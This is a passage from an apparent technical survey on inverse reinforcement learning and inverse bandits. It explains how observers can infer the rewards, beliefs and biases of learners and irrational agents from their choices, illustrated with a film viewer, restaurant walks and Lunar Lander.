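Ranking by time beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases and was often about as good as the true ranking. The true ranking also failed in the exception, the second stage of Ant, so the time order is probably not the main cause there. This is a strong result given how little T-REX assumes about the learner. The method also works on Hopper, where soft policy improvement failed. When Ramponi and colleagues ran T-REX with time order on their own recordings, it found a fairly good reward for Hopper, though not as good as LOGEL's, and failed on Reacher. They add that the comparison is unfair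 because T-REX was built for another purpose.

The objection that people do not improve steadily applies to time order too, but we can estimate how much unsteadiness the method tolerates. Brown and colleagues took the true ranking for the first stage of Hopper and swapped neighbouring demonstrations at random. Performance held up until about 15 percent of all pairs were in the wrong order. A learner who has the odd bad day stays within that limit. The limit is exceeded if she samples every genre in her first month and then, after one poor thriller, watches only comedies, because time order ranks this mistake above everything she did before it.

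These experiments do not show whether human learners stay within the limit. Brown and colleagues used recordings of novices playing five Atari games, and T-REX scored higher than the best of them in three. But they ranked these recordings by the players' true scores rather than by time.

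## What the pattern of exploration reveals: true payoffs or current beliefs

Most methods that infer a reward from a changing policy need either the policy itself or many recordings of it. But a film viewer leaves only one list of titles in the order she watched them, without recording how much she enjoyed each. Inferring an agent's average payoffs from such a list is what Guo and colleagues call the inverse bandit problem. The observer sees which arm the learner chose in every round but never sees a payoff. As in any bandit, the observer can recover only the gaps between the arms' average payoffs, unless it already knows the best arm's average payoff.

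Ranking the arms is fairly easy, since a competent learner ends up choosing good arms more often than bad ones. Estimating the gaps between their payoffs is harder, and researchers disagree about which gaps to estimate. Guo and colleagues try to recover the true gaps, while Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover the gaps that the learner believes in at the time, which may be wrong.

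### Giving up as a measurement

Suppose the learner uses successive elimination. It starts with every arm active, pulls each active arm once per pass, and keeps an average of what each has paid. After $n$ pulls of an arm, it puts a margin of

$$C(n) = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}$$

on either side of that arm's average, where $T$ is the total number of rounds. When an arm's average is at least $2C(n)$ below the highest one, the two margins no longer overlap, and the learner drops the arm for good.

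The observer cannot see the averages. But just before the learner dropped the arm, its average was less than $2C(n)$ below the leader's, and just afterwards it was at least that far below. One more pull hardly changes either quantity, so at that moment the difference must have been close to $2C(n)$. Guo and colleagues take this as their estimate of the gap:

$$\hat\Delta = 2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}.$$

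With $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, $2\ln T$ is about 18.42. If the learner drops an arm after about 1,842 pulls, the estimated gap is $2\sqrt{0.01} = 0.2$. If it drops the arm after about 460 pulls, a quarter as many, the estimate doubles to $2\sqrt{0.04} = 0.4$.

Strictly, the formula gives the difference between the learner's averages. It is also a good estimate of the true gap because the averages are fairly accurate by then. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.033 after 460 pulls of each arm and 0.016 after 1,842, which is about 8 percent of the gap in both cases. (The learner drops an arm at a moment when its average happens to look low, which biases the averages somewhat, and part of the proof deals with this.)

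Successive elimination tries an arm many times before giving up on it. A viewer who followed it over 10,000 films, with true gaps of 0.3 for comedies and 0.4 for dramas, would give up on dramas after about 460 of them and on comedies after about 819. She would need to plan on about 10,300 films for the accuracy guarantee to apply, so the estimator is clearly meant for software. Giving up on an arm after fewer than 74 pulls would imply a gap above 1, which is impossible on this scale. An observer could therefore tell that a viewer who abandons thrillers after one bad film is not using successive elimination.

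### A learner that never quite gives up

Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) play uses the same margins but never drops an arm permanently. In each round, the learner adds each arm's margin to its average and pulls the arm with the highest total. Repeatedly pulling that arm narrows its margin and lowers its total, until a less-tried arm has the highest total and the learner returns to it.

Here the observer looks for the last time the learner tried the worse arm before going back to its favourite. At that pull the worse arm had the higher total, and soon afterwards the favourite did, so the two totals were about equal. The difference between the averages must then be about the same as the difference between the margins:

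$$\hat\Delta = C(n_{\text{worse}}) - C(n_{\text{favourite}}).$$

If the learner has by then pulled the worse arm 300 times and the favourite 9,700 times, the margins are 0.248 and 0.044, and the estimated gap is 0.20.

Under successive elimination, an arm that the learner dropped after 300 pulls would have an estimated gap of 0.50, so the same count implies very different gaps under different rules. Guo and colleagues considered and rejected an estimator that ignores which rule the learner uses. In theory, an efficient learner pulls a bad arm roughly $\ln T/\Delta^2$ times, up to a constant factor, and the estimator picks a value for that constant and solves for the gap $\Delta$. But the right constant varies from arm to arm, and Guo and colleagues show that the resulting error does not shrink however long the observer watches.

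Not knowing how wide the learner makes its margins does less harm, as long as the observer knows the rule. All the estimated gaps are wrong by the same factor, so the observer can still tell that dramas fall short of thrillers by a third more than comedies do.

### Exploration that reveals nothing

Some no-regret learners reveal nothing about the size of the gaps between the arms' payoffs. In explore-then-commit, the learner chooses at random for about $T^{2/3}$ rounds, which is 464 rounds out of 10,000, and then pulls only the arm with the best average from those rounds. The random choices don't depend on the payoffs, so an observer learns which arm did best but not by how much. Successive elimination and UCB are informative because how long they keep trying an arm depends on its payoffs. The no-regret property alone does not ensure this, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found.

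Even with a cooperative learner there is a limit to the observer's accuracy. Let $n_i$ be the number of times the learner pulls a bad arm $i$, whose true average is $\mu_i$. Guo and colleagues prove that no estimator can guarantee an expected error below

$$\frac{1}{16}\min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[n_i]}}\right).$$

The proof compares two bandits that are identical except that the mean payoff of arm $i$ differs by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[n_i]}$. This difference is too small to detect reliably from about $\mathbb{E}[n_i]$ noisy payoffs. The learner knows about the arm only through those payoffs, so its choices contain no more information about the arm than the payoffs do. Any estimator must therefore do badly on at least one of the two bandits. For an expert who never pulls the arm, the lower bound on error is 1/16, or about 0.06, no matter how long the record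 is. After 460 pulls it is about 0.003.

The same limit applies to an observer who sees every payoff. The estimators for successive elimination and UCB come within a constant and a logarithmic factor of this limit, so an observer who knows the rule loses little by not seeing the payoffs.

### The learner pays for the observer's accuracy

With two arms, all the learner's regret comes from the worse arm, so the observer's error is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta/\text{regret}}$, and halving it takes four times the regret. In the examples with a gap of $\Delta = 0.2$, the elimination learner loses 368 units of payoff on the worse arm, and the standard error of that arm's average is at most 0.012. The UCB learner loses only 60 units, and the standard error is at most 0.029.

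It is therefore hard to infer rewards from an efficient learner. The number of times it pulls a bad arm grows only with the logarithm of $T$, so the observer's error falls as $1/\sqrt{\ln T}$. Going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million doubles the logarithm and reduces the error by just 29 percent.

Anyone who controls the learner can speed up reward inference by widening the learner's margins. Guo and colleagues study versions of the learner whose regret grows as $T^{\alpha}$ instead of $\ln T$. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and 10,000 rounds, an elimination learner drops an arm with a gap of 0.4 after 1,800 pulls instead of 460. This could suit a laboratory that wants to learn more from its experiment logs later, but it doesn't help an observer whose learner is a person.

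In two-armed simulations of a UCB learner over 500 to 5,000 rounds, the observer's squared error fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to the learner's regret, as the theory predicts. With four arms, the observer had the most trouble estimating the payoffs of the worst arms, because the learner tried them least.

### Batteries, genes and films

Guo and colleagues wanted to extract more information from experiment logs. If a laboratory has used a bandit algorithm to find the charging protocol that makes a battery last longest, the log of which protocols it tried could be used to estimate the lifetimes of all the others without repeating the experiment. To test this, they took 20 charging protocols from an existing dataset of 224 and simulated a UCB learner searching among them. Average lifetimes ranged from 573 to 1,208 cycles in the high-temperature setting and from 901 to 962 in the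 low-temperature one. The estimates improved as the learner ran more trials. Protocols with similar lifetimes in both settings were easier to estimate at low temperature, where the alternatives were closer in lifetime and the learner kept trying these protocols for longer.

In another test, the arms were fruit-fly genes, and the payoff came from a fluorescence measurement of how well an influenza virus replicated after researchers switched off the gene. The observer followed one gene in pools of 100, 200 and 400 genes. The observer's error hardly depended on pool size, which is encouraging for large experiments.

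Both tests used real data only to set the averages and the noise. A computer simulated the payoffs and the learner, and the observer knew the learner's margins, which the experimenters had rescaled to suit the noise. Some of the battery runs had 70,000 trials, far more batteries than a laboratory is likely to test. The results show that the estimators work on realistic sets of gaps, but this work does not yet include a test on the log of an actual experiment.

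In all these cases, the learner finds out nothing about the other arms by pulling one. But a viewer who finds one slow film tedious can guess how she will feel about another. *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) describes each arm by a list of features $a$, and the arm's average payoff is the weighted sum $\langle a, \theta\rangle$, where $\theta$ holds the learner's tastes. The learner may drop a film it has barely tried because of what it learned from similar ones, so the number of pulls no longer measures the gap.

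Guha and colleagues assume that the learner uses phased elimination, which proceeds in phases of increasing length. The learner estimates $\theta$ afresh in each phase, and at the end of phase $\ell$ it drops every arm whose estimated payoff is more than $2 \times 2^{-\ell}$ below the best. If it drops an arm in phase 6, that arm's estimated payoff was within 0.063 of the best in phase 5 but more than 0.031 below the best in phase 6, so its gap lies roughly between those two values. The observer selects arms that the learner dropped in the last phase, one for each feature, with directions as different as possible. It assigns them all the same approximate payoff and solves for $\theta$ by least squares.

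The error shrinks as $T^{-(\omega-1)/(2\omega)}$, where $\omega > 1$ describes how smooth the set of arms is around the best one. This gives $T^{-1/4}$ for $\omega = 2$ and approaches $T^{-1/2}$ for very smooth sets, which matches the lower bound that Guha and colleagues prove. Either rate is much faster than $1/\sqrt{\ln T}$. But the learner again incurs more regret, which grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ under phased elimination.

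Guha and colleagues tested this by building taste vectors from real ratings in the MovieLens dataset and simulating ten users who chose among 4,000 films by phased elimination. They did the same with Amazon music reviews. The table shows the error in the inferred tastes as a fraction of the true taste vector's length.

| Features | Films: observer | Films: learner | Music: observer | Music: learner |
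|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.004 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.59 |

An error of 0.50 is large, though the learner hardly did better with eight features and did worse on music. One likely reason the observer can beat the learner is that the method gives the observer the best arm and its payoff, neither of which the learner knows. Real people supplied the ratings but not the order of the choices, so the experiment does not show how closely real viewers follow phased elimination.

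### Recovering what the learner believes

Guo and colleagues estimate the true differences in payoff by first inferring the learner's beliefs. They use the time when the learner gives up on an option to infer the difference between the average payoffs it has seen, and a theorem limits how far those averages can be from the true payoffs. For some purposes, it is better to infer only the beliefs.

Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, give the example of liver transplants. Doctors' understanding of which patient and organ features matter has changed many times over the decades. A health authority may want to know whether a new guideline changed what doctors do, which requires knowing how much weight they gave each feature in a given year, not how much it deserved. Hüyük and colleagues infer the whole sequence of beliefs from recorded decisions. One version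 of their method assumes that doctors update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the other assumes only that behaviour changes smoothly. Guha and colleagues point out that the approach works well in experiments but isn't guaranteed to converge on the right answer.

The distinction also affects how we judge the observer who concluded from the viewer's first ten films that she preferred comedies to thrillers. The observer was wrong about her tastes, but may have been right about what she believed after seeing only one thriller.

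Petriconi and colleagues offer guarantees for recovering beliefs, and they do so for learners who choose at random. Guo and colleagues had left such learners as an open problem, an important one because people randomise too. The standard example is Thompson sampling. The learner's belief about each arm is a probability distribution. In each round, it draws one value from every distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw, so it chooses each arm as often as it believes that arm to be the best. There is no simple formula that leads from these choice probabilities back to the beliefs, so Petriconi and colleagues use a close relative that has one:

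$$q_a = v\!\left(\frac{m_a - \kappa}{\sigma_a}\right).$$

Here $q_a$ is the probability of choosing arm $a$, $m_a$ is the payoff the learner expects from it, and $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the learner's belief about that payoff. The function $v$ rises from 0 to 1 and can be, for example, the cumulative normal distribution or another function with better regret guarantees. The number $\kappa$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

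Solving for the expected payoff gives $m_a = \kappa + \sigma_a v^{-1}(q_a)$. The observer does not know $\kappa$, but it is the same for every arm and cancels when the observer compares an arm with the one the learner pulled most often, $b$:

$$\hat\Delta_a = \sigma_b\, v^{-1}(q_b) - \sigma_a\, v^{-1}(q_a).$$

The observer can work out the standard deviations without seeing any payoffs. If the noise and the learner's initial beliefs are normal and the arms are independent, then $1/\sigma_a^2 = 1/\sigma_0^2 + n_a/s^2$, where $\sigma_0$ is the initial standard deviation, $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $n_a$ is the number of times the learner has pulled arm $a$. The values of the payoffs affect only the mean of the learner's belief about the arm.

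Suppose there are two arms, we use the normal distribution for $v$, and both standard deviations are 0.2, as they are after 24 pulls of each arm when $\sigma_0 = s = 1$. If the learner chooses the arms with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the inverse normal function gives 0.524 and −0.524. These differ by 1.049, so the believed gap is $0.2 \times 1.049 \approx 0.21$.

This number is exactly what the learner believes, but it is weak evidence about the true gap. The learner's own estimate of the difference between the arms has a standard deviation of 0.28, which leaves a 23 percent chance that the arm it currently prefers is the worse one. More pulls would bring its belief closer to the truth, but they would also make it more certain which arm is better, which would make its beliefs harder to recover.

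### Why confident learners are hard to read

Suppose the observer's estimate of the larger probability is slightly off, at 0.705 instead of 0.70. The inferred gap rises from 0.210 to 0.216. If the learner is much more confident, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the believed gap is 0.93, and the same error of 0.005 raises the inferred gap to 1.03, a change about 17 times as large. The inverse normal function is much steeper near 0 and 1 than in the middle, so once the learner is nearly certain, very different beliefs lead to almost the same behaviour.

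Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only "relevant rounds", in which the learner chose an arm other than its overall favourite and both arms had at least a minimum probability $p_0$ of being chosen. Rounds in which the learner chose its favourite are no use here because the gap between the favourite and itself is zero.

Let $\eta$ be the largest error in any of the estimated probabilities, and let $c$ be the steepest slope of $v^{-1}$ between $p_0 - 2\eta$ and $1 - p_0 + 2\eta$. In a relevant round, the error in the inferred gap is at most $(\sigma_a + \sigma_b)\,c\,\eta$. The main theorem adds up the errors in all relevant rounds and divides by the total number of rounds. If the learner follows the formula exactly, its initial variances are at most 1, and $2\eta$ is less than $p_0$, the result is at most

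$$c\,\eta\left(\frac{(\sqrt{2}\,s+1)\sqrt{G_T}+2s}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{m+1}{T}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the number of rounds in which the learner chose something other than its favourite. $G_T$ is the most that $T$ payoffs can reveal about the arms, and it grows roughly as the logarithm of $T$. For a no-regret learner with a unique best arm, the whole expression goes to zero as $T$ grows.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the theorem's measure divides by the total number of rounds, not just the relevant ones. As the learner settles on a favourite, relevant rounds become rare, and the measure falls even if the inferred gaps are no more accurate. Petriconi and colleagues give the same warning about their simulations with eight arms. The average error within relevant rounds is more informative, and the bound for a single round is a better guide to it.

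### Where the probabilities come from

A single choice does not reveal the probabilities the learner drew it from. Petriconi and colleagues get around this with learners that update their probabilities only between batches, so the observer can estimate them by counting choices within a batch. With four arms, 20,000 rounds and batches of 500, their formula guarantees with 95 percent confidence that no estimated probability is off by more than 0.094. The minimum probability $p_0$ must then be above 0.19. With batches of 2,000, this bound falls to 0.043 and $p_0$ can be as low as 0.09, but the learner updates its beliefs only nine times before the last batch.

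The simulations used four arms with average payoffs of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 and a noise variance of 1, and each experiment was repeated 100 times. When the observer knew the exact probabilities, it recovered the believed gaps perfectly, as the algebra implies. When it had to estimate them by counting, larger batches gave better estimates. A higher $p_0$ made the inversion more stable but left fewer rounds to use.

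When a learner updates after every choice, the observer can estimate its current probabilities from its last 20, 50 or 100 choices. Petriconi and colleagues also tried this, without claiming a guarantee. In the two-arm example, the learner had made only 48 choices in total when both standard deviations reached 0.2, and its beliefs had kept changing throughout. Recovering beliefs works best early on, when the observer has the least data for estimating probabilities.

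The observer may also have the wrong model of the learner. In further simulations with 2,000 rounds, the observer applied the inversion to Thompson sampling and two other randomised rules, Maillard sampling and Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration. The errors were smallest for Thompson sampling and largest for Maillard sampling. These tests were fairly easy because the observer knew the exact choice probabilities, and the experimenters kept only runs in which these probabilities stayed within 0.2 of the assumed formula's values. With eight arms and the normal version of the formula, only three Maillard runs met this condition. The experimenters also set $p_0$ to 0.4, which restricts the test to rounds in which the learner was nearly undecided between two arms. With equal standard deviations and the normal formula, the believed gap in such a round is at most about half a standard deviation.

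Petriconi and colleagues describe the normal version as a highly accurate approximation to Thompson sampling, but with two arms the difference is noticeable. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.2 and the learner believes the gap between the arms is 0.15. If it uses Thompson sampling itself, it chooses the better-looking arm 70 percent of the time. The inversion then gives a gap of 0.21, which is 41 percent too high. It still correctly identifies which arm the learner believes is better, and an observer who knew the learner was using Thompson sampling could correct the size of the gap.

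Mistakes about the learner's starting point matter less in the long run. When the observer assumed an initial variance between one quarter and four times the true value, the resulting errors were largest at the beginning and generally shrank as the learner gathered experience. They were worst when the mistake concerned the best arm, because every gap is measured against that arm.

### Which target to choose

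Petriconi and colleagues present their assumptions as weaker than those of Guo and colleagues because the observer does not need to know the learner's exact choice rule, but they assume more in other respects.

| | What the observer recovers | What it must know about the learner | Most informative choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | True gaps | The rule (elimination or UCB), the width of its margins and the number of rounds | The last tries of each arm |
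| Guha and colleagues | True tastes for features | The settings of phased elimination, the active arms in each phase, and the best arm and its payoff | Arms dropped in the last phase |
| Petriconi and colleagues | Believed gaps | Choice probabilities, roughly how beliefs lead to them, the noise and the initial uncertainty | Rounds in which the learner is undecided |

For a film service that wants to please the viewer, the true gaps are the better target. They also remain useful when circumstances change. If the service loses its thrillers, it needs to know how comedies compare with dramas, which it cannot learn from her favourite genre alone. Her beliefs are the better target for predicting or explaining her choices. They can also show where information would help. If her choices suggest she expects not to enjoy thrillers, but the service has other evidence that she would, it can recommend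 a good one. Petriconi and colleagues add that a second learner could use the first learner's beliefs as a head start, even if those beliefs are biased. They also warn that inferred gaps may expose preferences a user would rather keep private.

Some observers need neither the true payoffs nor the learner's current beliefs. Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, discard the early, exploratory part of the record and fit a policy to the rest. They don't try to recover the exact reward, since many different rewards would rank the options the same way. With $N$ rounds of data, the payoff lost by following the fitted policy shrinks at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, which matches the efficiency of a learner who sees every payoff. The method works only if, after the cut-off, the learner picks the best option more than half the time in every situation. A viewer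 who has wrongly given up on thrillers fails this condition, and a service that imitated her would keep showing her comedies.

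## Modelling what a person does not know and how they are inconsistent

If a viewer has mistakenly given up on thrillers, an observer who copies her late choices will be misled, and so will one who assumes that her choices improve with time. Another approach is to model her ignorance. The observer lists what the viewer might not know and what mistakes she might make in planning, gives each possibility a prior probability, and uses her behaviour to infer which possibilities are true together with what she prefers.

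Suppose a town has two restaurants, A and B, and the observer sees a woman go to A. Beforehand, the observer thinks that either restaurant is equally likely to be her favourite. Forty percent of the people in town do not know that B exists, and they go to A whatever their tastes. The rest know both and pick their favourite 90 percent of the time. If she prefers A, the probability that she goes there is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.94$. If she prefers B, it is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.46$. Bayes' rule gives

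$$P(\text{prefers A} \mid \text{goes to A}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.94}{0.5 \times 0.94 + 0.5 \times 0.46} \approx 0.67.$$

An observer who assumes that everybody is informed gets 0.90 from the same visit.

The two observers disagree more if she keeps going to A. After ten visits in a row, the one who assumes that she is informed is almost certain that she prefers A. The other puts the chance at 60 percent, lower than after the first visit. An informed person who picks the wrong restaurant one time in ten would probably have gone to B by now, so this observer thinks there is a 79 percent chance that she has never heard of it. The observer would learn more than the extra visits reveal if someone mentioned B to her after her first visit. If she still returned to A, the probability that she prefers A would rise to 95 percent.

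### Beliefs and temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a fuller model of this kind. It starts with an agent that knows everything and weighs all rewards equally, however late they come. The agent chooses by the Boltzmann formula, and the expected utility of an action is

$$EU_s[a] = U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{s'}[a']\big],$$

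where $U$ is the reward function and $a'$ is the action the agent expects to choose next.

Evans and colleagues extend this agent in two ways. In one, the agent is uncertain about the state of the world, such as which restaurants are open, and assigns a probability $p(s)$ to each possible state. When it observes $o$, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, $p(s \mid o) \propto p(s)\,p(o \mid s)$, and averages expected utility over the states it still considers possible.

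The other extension is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists and economists use to describe temptation and procrastination. A reward $d$ steps away has weight $1/(1+kd)$, where $k$ sets how impatient the agent is. With $k = 1$ and steps of one day, $110 tomorrow has a present value of $55, so the agent would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days has a present value of $3.44 and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, it changes its mind and takes the $100. Exponential discounting never causes such reversals, because each extra day of delay shrinks a reward's value by the same proportion.

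With this discounting, expected utility also depends on the delay $d$ from which the agent looks at an action:

$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big].$$

To use this formula, the agent has to predict its own next action $a'$. A naive agent assumes it will still see things as it does today, so it computes $a'$ with delay $d+1$. A sophisticated agent knows it will treat the next step as the present by then, so it computes $a'$ with delay 0.

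### Two walks to lunch

Evans and colleagues put these agents on a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut store. One branch is slightly closer to the start, and the other lies on the shortest path to the cafe. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a meal can be tempting at first and disappointing afterwards.

For example, let a doughnut give 6 on arrival and −4 a step later, and let a cafe meal give 4 and then another 4. The nearer doughnut branch is three steps away and the other is four. The cafe is six steps away by the short path and eight by a detour that avoids the doughnuts. With $k = 1$, the options look like this:

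| Option | Value from the start | Value at the door of the second doughnut branch |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut branch | 0.70 | – |
| Second doughnut branch | 0.53 | 4.00 |
| Cafe by the short path | 1.07 | 2.33 |
| Cafe by the detour | 0.84 | – |

Alice, who is naive, sets out for the cafe by the short path, reaches the doughnut store and goes in. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She foresees that on the short path she would stop for doughnuts, which are worth only 0.53 to her when judged from the start, so she takes the detour.

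If Alice simply wanted a doughnut, she would have gone to the nearer branch, and if she simply wanted the cafe, she would have kept walking. An observer who makes the usual assumption that people err only at random has to call her walk a mistake. Naive planning can explain it, provided that she values the cafe enough to set out for it but not enough to resist the doughnut on the way. In the example, each of the cafe's two rewards must then lie between about 2.6 and 6.9. That makes the whole meal worth between 5.2 and 13.7, against 2 for a doughnut, so the trip is evidence that she values the cafe more, even though it ended with a doughnut.

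The observer does not know in advance which explanation is right. Evans and colleagues collect everything unknown about the agent in $\theta = (p(s), U, Y, k, \beta)$, where $Y$ records whether the agent discounts and, if so, whether it is naive or sophisticated, and $\beta$ is the parameter of the Boltzmann formula. For a sequence of actions $a_{0:T}$, the observer computes

$$P(\theta \mid a_{0:T}) \propto P(a_{0:T} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

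They gave each component a uniform prior over a limited range and did the calculation exactly on a grid of values.

The result is often a set of possible combinations of beliefs and preferences. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have taken her detour to avoid temptation, or she may have been heading for noodles without knowing about the closure. The more confident she was that the shop was open, the more strongly her walk suggests that she likes noodles. If she thought it was closed, the walk is no evidence of how much she likes them.

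### Comparison with human judges

Evans and colleagues had no record of anyone's true preferences to check the model against, so they compared its conclusions with those of people who looked at the same walks.

In the first experiment, 120 people rated four explanations of Alice's or Beth's walk. They knew that the walker was well informed, and they had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth. In the second experiment, 31 people explained Alice's walk in their own words and 40 explained Beth's, without knowing what the walker knew or liked. The model and the human judges agreed on the top three explanations in both cases. Both favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation, which fits these walks only if the rewards fall within a narrow range.

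In the third experiment, 50 participants saw three walks by one person, who ended up at the doughnut store twice and at the cafe once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the cafe, and 54 percent of the participants thought so too. A version of the model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the cafe visit only as noise.

The 54 percent has a margin of error of seven points, so it is compatible with the judges being evenly split. Still, it counts against the idea that people assume someone likes best whatever she chooses most often. But the walkers were invented, and the agreement shows only that the model's inferences resemble people's, which may be wrong in the same way. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

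### Which part of the model learns

Only the agent's beliefs $p(s)$ change with experience. An agent that walks to the noodle shop and finds it closed will go elsewhere next time, and an observer can work out what it knew before and after. The agent's impatience, noise, tastes and naivety stay fixed, so Alice would set out for the cafe and end up with a doughnut every day for a year. A real person might well start taking the detour after a week.

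The agent also knows from the start what it would enjoy, whereas the film viewer does not yet know how much she likes thrillers. The model can represent her if the state of the world includes whether thrillers suit her, which she learns about by watching some. She is then a Bayesian bandit learner, and the observer has to infer her initial beliefs about every genre as well as her true tastes. Evans and colleagues did not test such a case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues class Evans's method among those that assume a fixed human policy, which is fair if the policy can take the agent's current beliefs as an input.

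Later work still fits several shortcomings at once. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates language models' preferences together with discounting, limited planning, a tendency to repeat earlier actions, and occasional choices that don't depend on the options' values. These too are lasting features of the agent rather than stages in its learning.

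### False beliefs about what actions do

Alice may be wrong about which shops are open, but she knows where each step will take her. A novice pilot doesn't know exactly how her actions will move the craft. If she underestimates gravity, she fires the engine too late and hits the ground. An observer who assumes she understands the physics must conclude that she fired late by accident or wanted to crash.

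Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model such a person as someone who acts almost optimally in a world that works the way she believes it does. Let $T$ be her beliefs about what her actions lead to. On a task $i$ with reward $R_i$, she chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q_i(s,a))$, where

$$Q_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big], \qquad V_i(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp(Q_i(s,a)).$$

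Let $T$ be the person's beliefs about where each action leads. The observer first watches her on tasks whose rewards it knows and looks for the $T$ that makes her actions most probable. It then uses this $T$ to infer the reward on a new task. The first stage needs several tasks, because with just one the observer could explain anything she does by supposing that she expects every action to lead straight to the goal.

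In a simulated grid world, ordinary IRL failed to recover the rewards of a user with false beliefs, while an observer who had first learned those beliefs recovered the rewards accurately. An observer who estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the one who learned the beliefs first.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The physics that best explained their play ran more slowly than the real game. Reddy and colleagues used this slower physics to infer where a player was trying to go next, and had the computer take the action that would actually lead there. With this help, the players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Inferring the players'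 beliefs therefore helped the computer assist them. Only the simulation tested whether correcting for false beliefs also improves the inference of rewards, so that question remains open for humans.

Reddy and colleagues assume that the beliefs in $T$ do not change. They consider this reasonable for people who have practised but still find the controls unintuitive. The assumption is less convincing for beginners, and perhaps even for these players, who mostly agreed that they had improved over time when they had assistance (5.83 out of 7, against 3.08 without assistance).

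Sometimes the observer lacks information that the person had. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out that medical records can omit things the doctor saw, which makes a good decision look poor. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions look optimal. Without this step, an observer may wrongly model the doctor as lacking information.

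### Any behaviour fits any reward

Each shortcoming the observer adds to its model of a person gives it another way to explain the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when the observer assumes nothing about how rational the person is. They use the term "planner" for the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, so a person with planner $p$ and reward $R$ behaves according to $\pi = p(R)$. The observer sees $\pi$ and tries to infer $R$.

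Their first theorem states that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward $R$, there is a planner with $p(R) = \pi$. The proof takes one line: let $p$ ignore the reward and always return $\pi$. Among the pairs that fit the viewer's first ten films are these:

- She is indifferent to all films, and her planner outputs this list regardless.
- She wanted exactly these films in this order and planned perfectly.
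- She wanted to avoid exactly these films and is perfectly bad at getting what she wants.

A fourth, more troubling pair takes a sensible explanation of her behaviour, reverses the sign of her reward, and has her planner pursue the opposite of the reward it is given. This pair predicts the same behaviour as the original explanation, but a recommender that uses it will show her whatever she likes least.

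This ambiguity is worse than the one that reward shaping causes. An observer who knows the planner can narrow down the reward by watching the same agent in a second environment. Rawat and Rust report a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments allow a reward to transfer even when the observer cannot fully identify it. If the observer doesn't know the planner, new environments may not help, because the planner that ignores the reward can produce the observed policy in each of them.

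### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the three pairs in the list above, because they are about as simple as any explanation that fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward yields the policy, so the shortest program for the policy is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits the behaviour. Adding a few lines to the policy's program is enough to produce any of the three pairs. Reversing both signs also adds only a few lines, so a sensible pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

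A sensible pair is probably more complex than the contrived ones, because it has to include how strong each of the person's biases is. For example, people's estimates of what something is worth drift towards irrelevant numbers they have just seen, and the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim without proving it, and they label it a conjecture. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible pair has the shortest description. Even if the conjecture is false, we still cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's reward from its exact opposite.

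A recent result shows the same problem in the pairwise comparisons that companies use to train language models. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the log-odds that a person prefers item $i$ to item $j$ are

$$\ell_{ij} = \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j) + \eta_{ij},$$

where $v$ is what the items are worth to her, $\beta_{ij}$ is how much attention she pays, and $\eta_{ij}$ is her default leaning when she pays none. Suppose that she picks a thriller over a comedy 30 percent of the time, which gives log-odds of −0.85. She may find thrillers worse by 0.85. Or she may find them better by 1 but pay half attention and lean towards comedies by 1.35. Any values at all fit the data if the defaults are free, so neither more comparisons nor a prior over rewards can settle the matter. If there are no defaults, the comparisons reveal which item in each pair she prefers, but unknown attention still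 hides by how much.

### The same argument for learners

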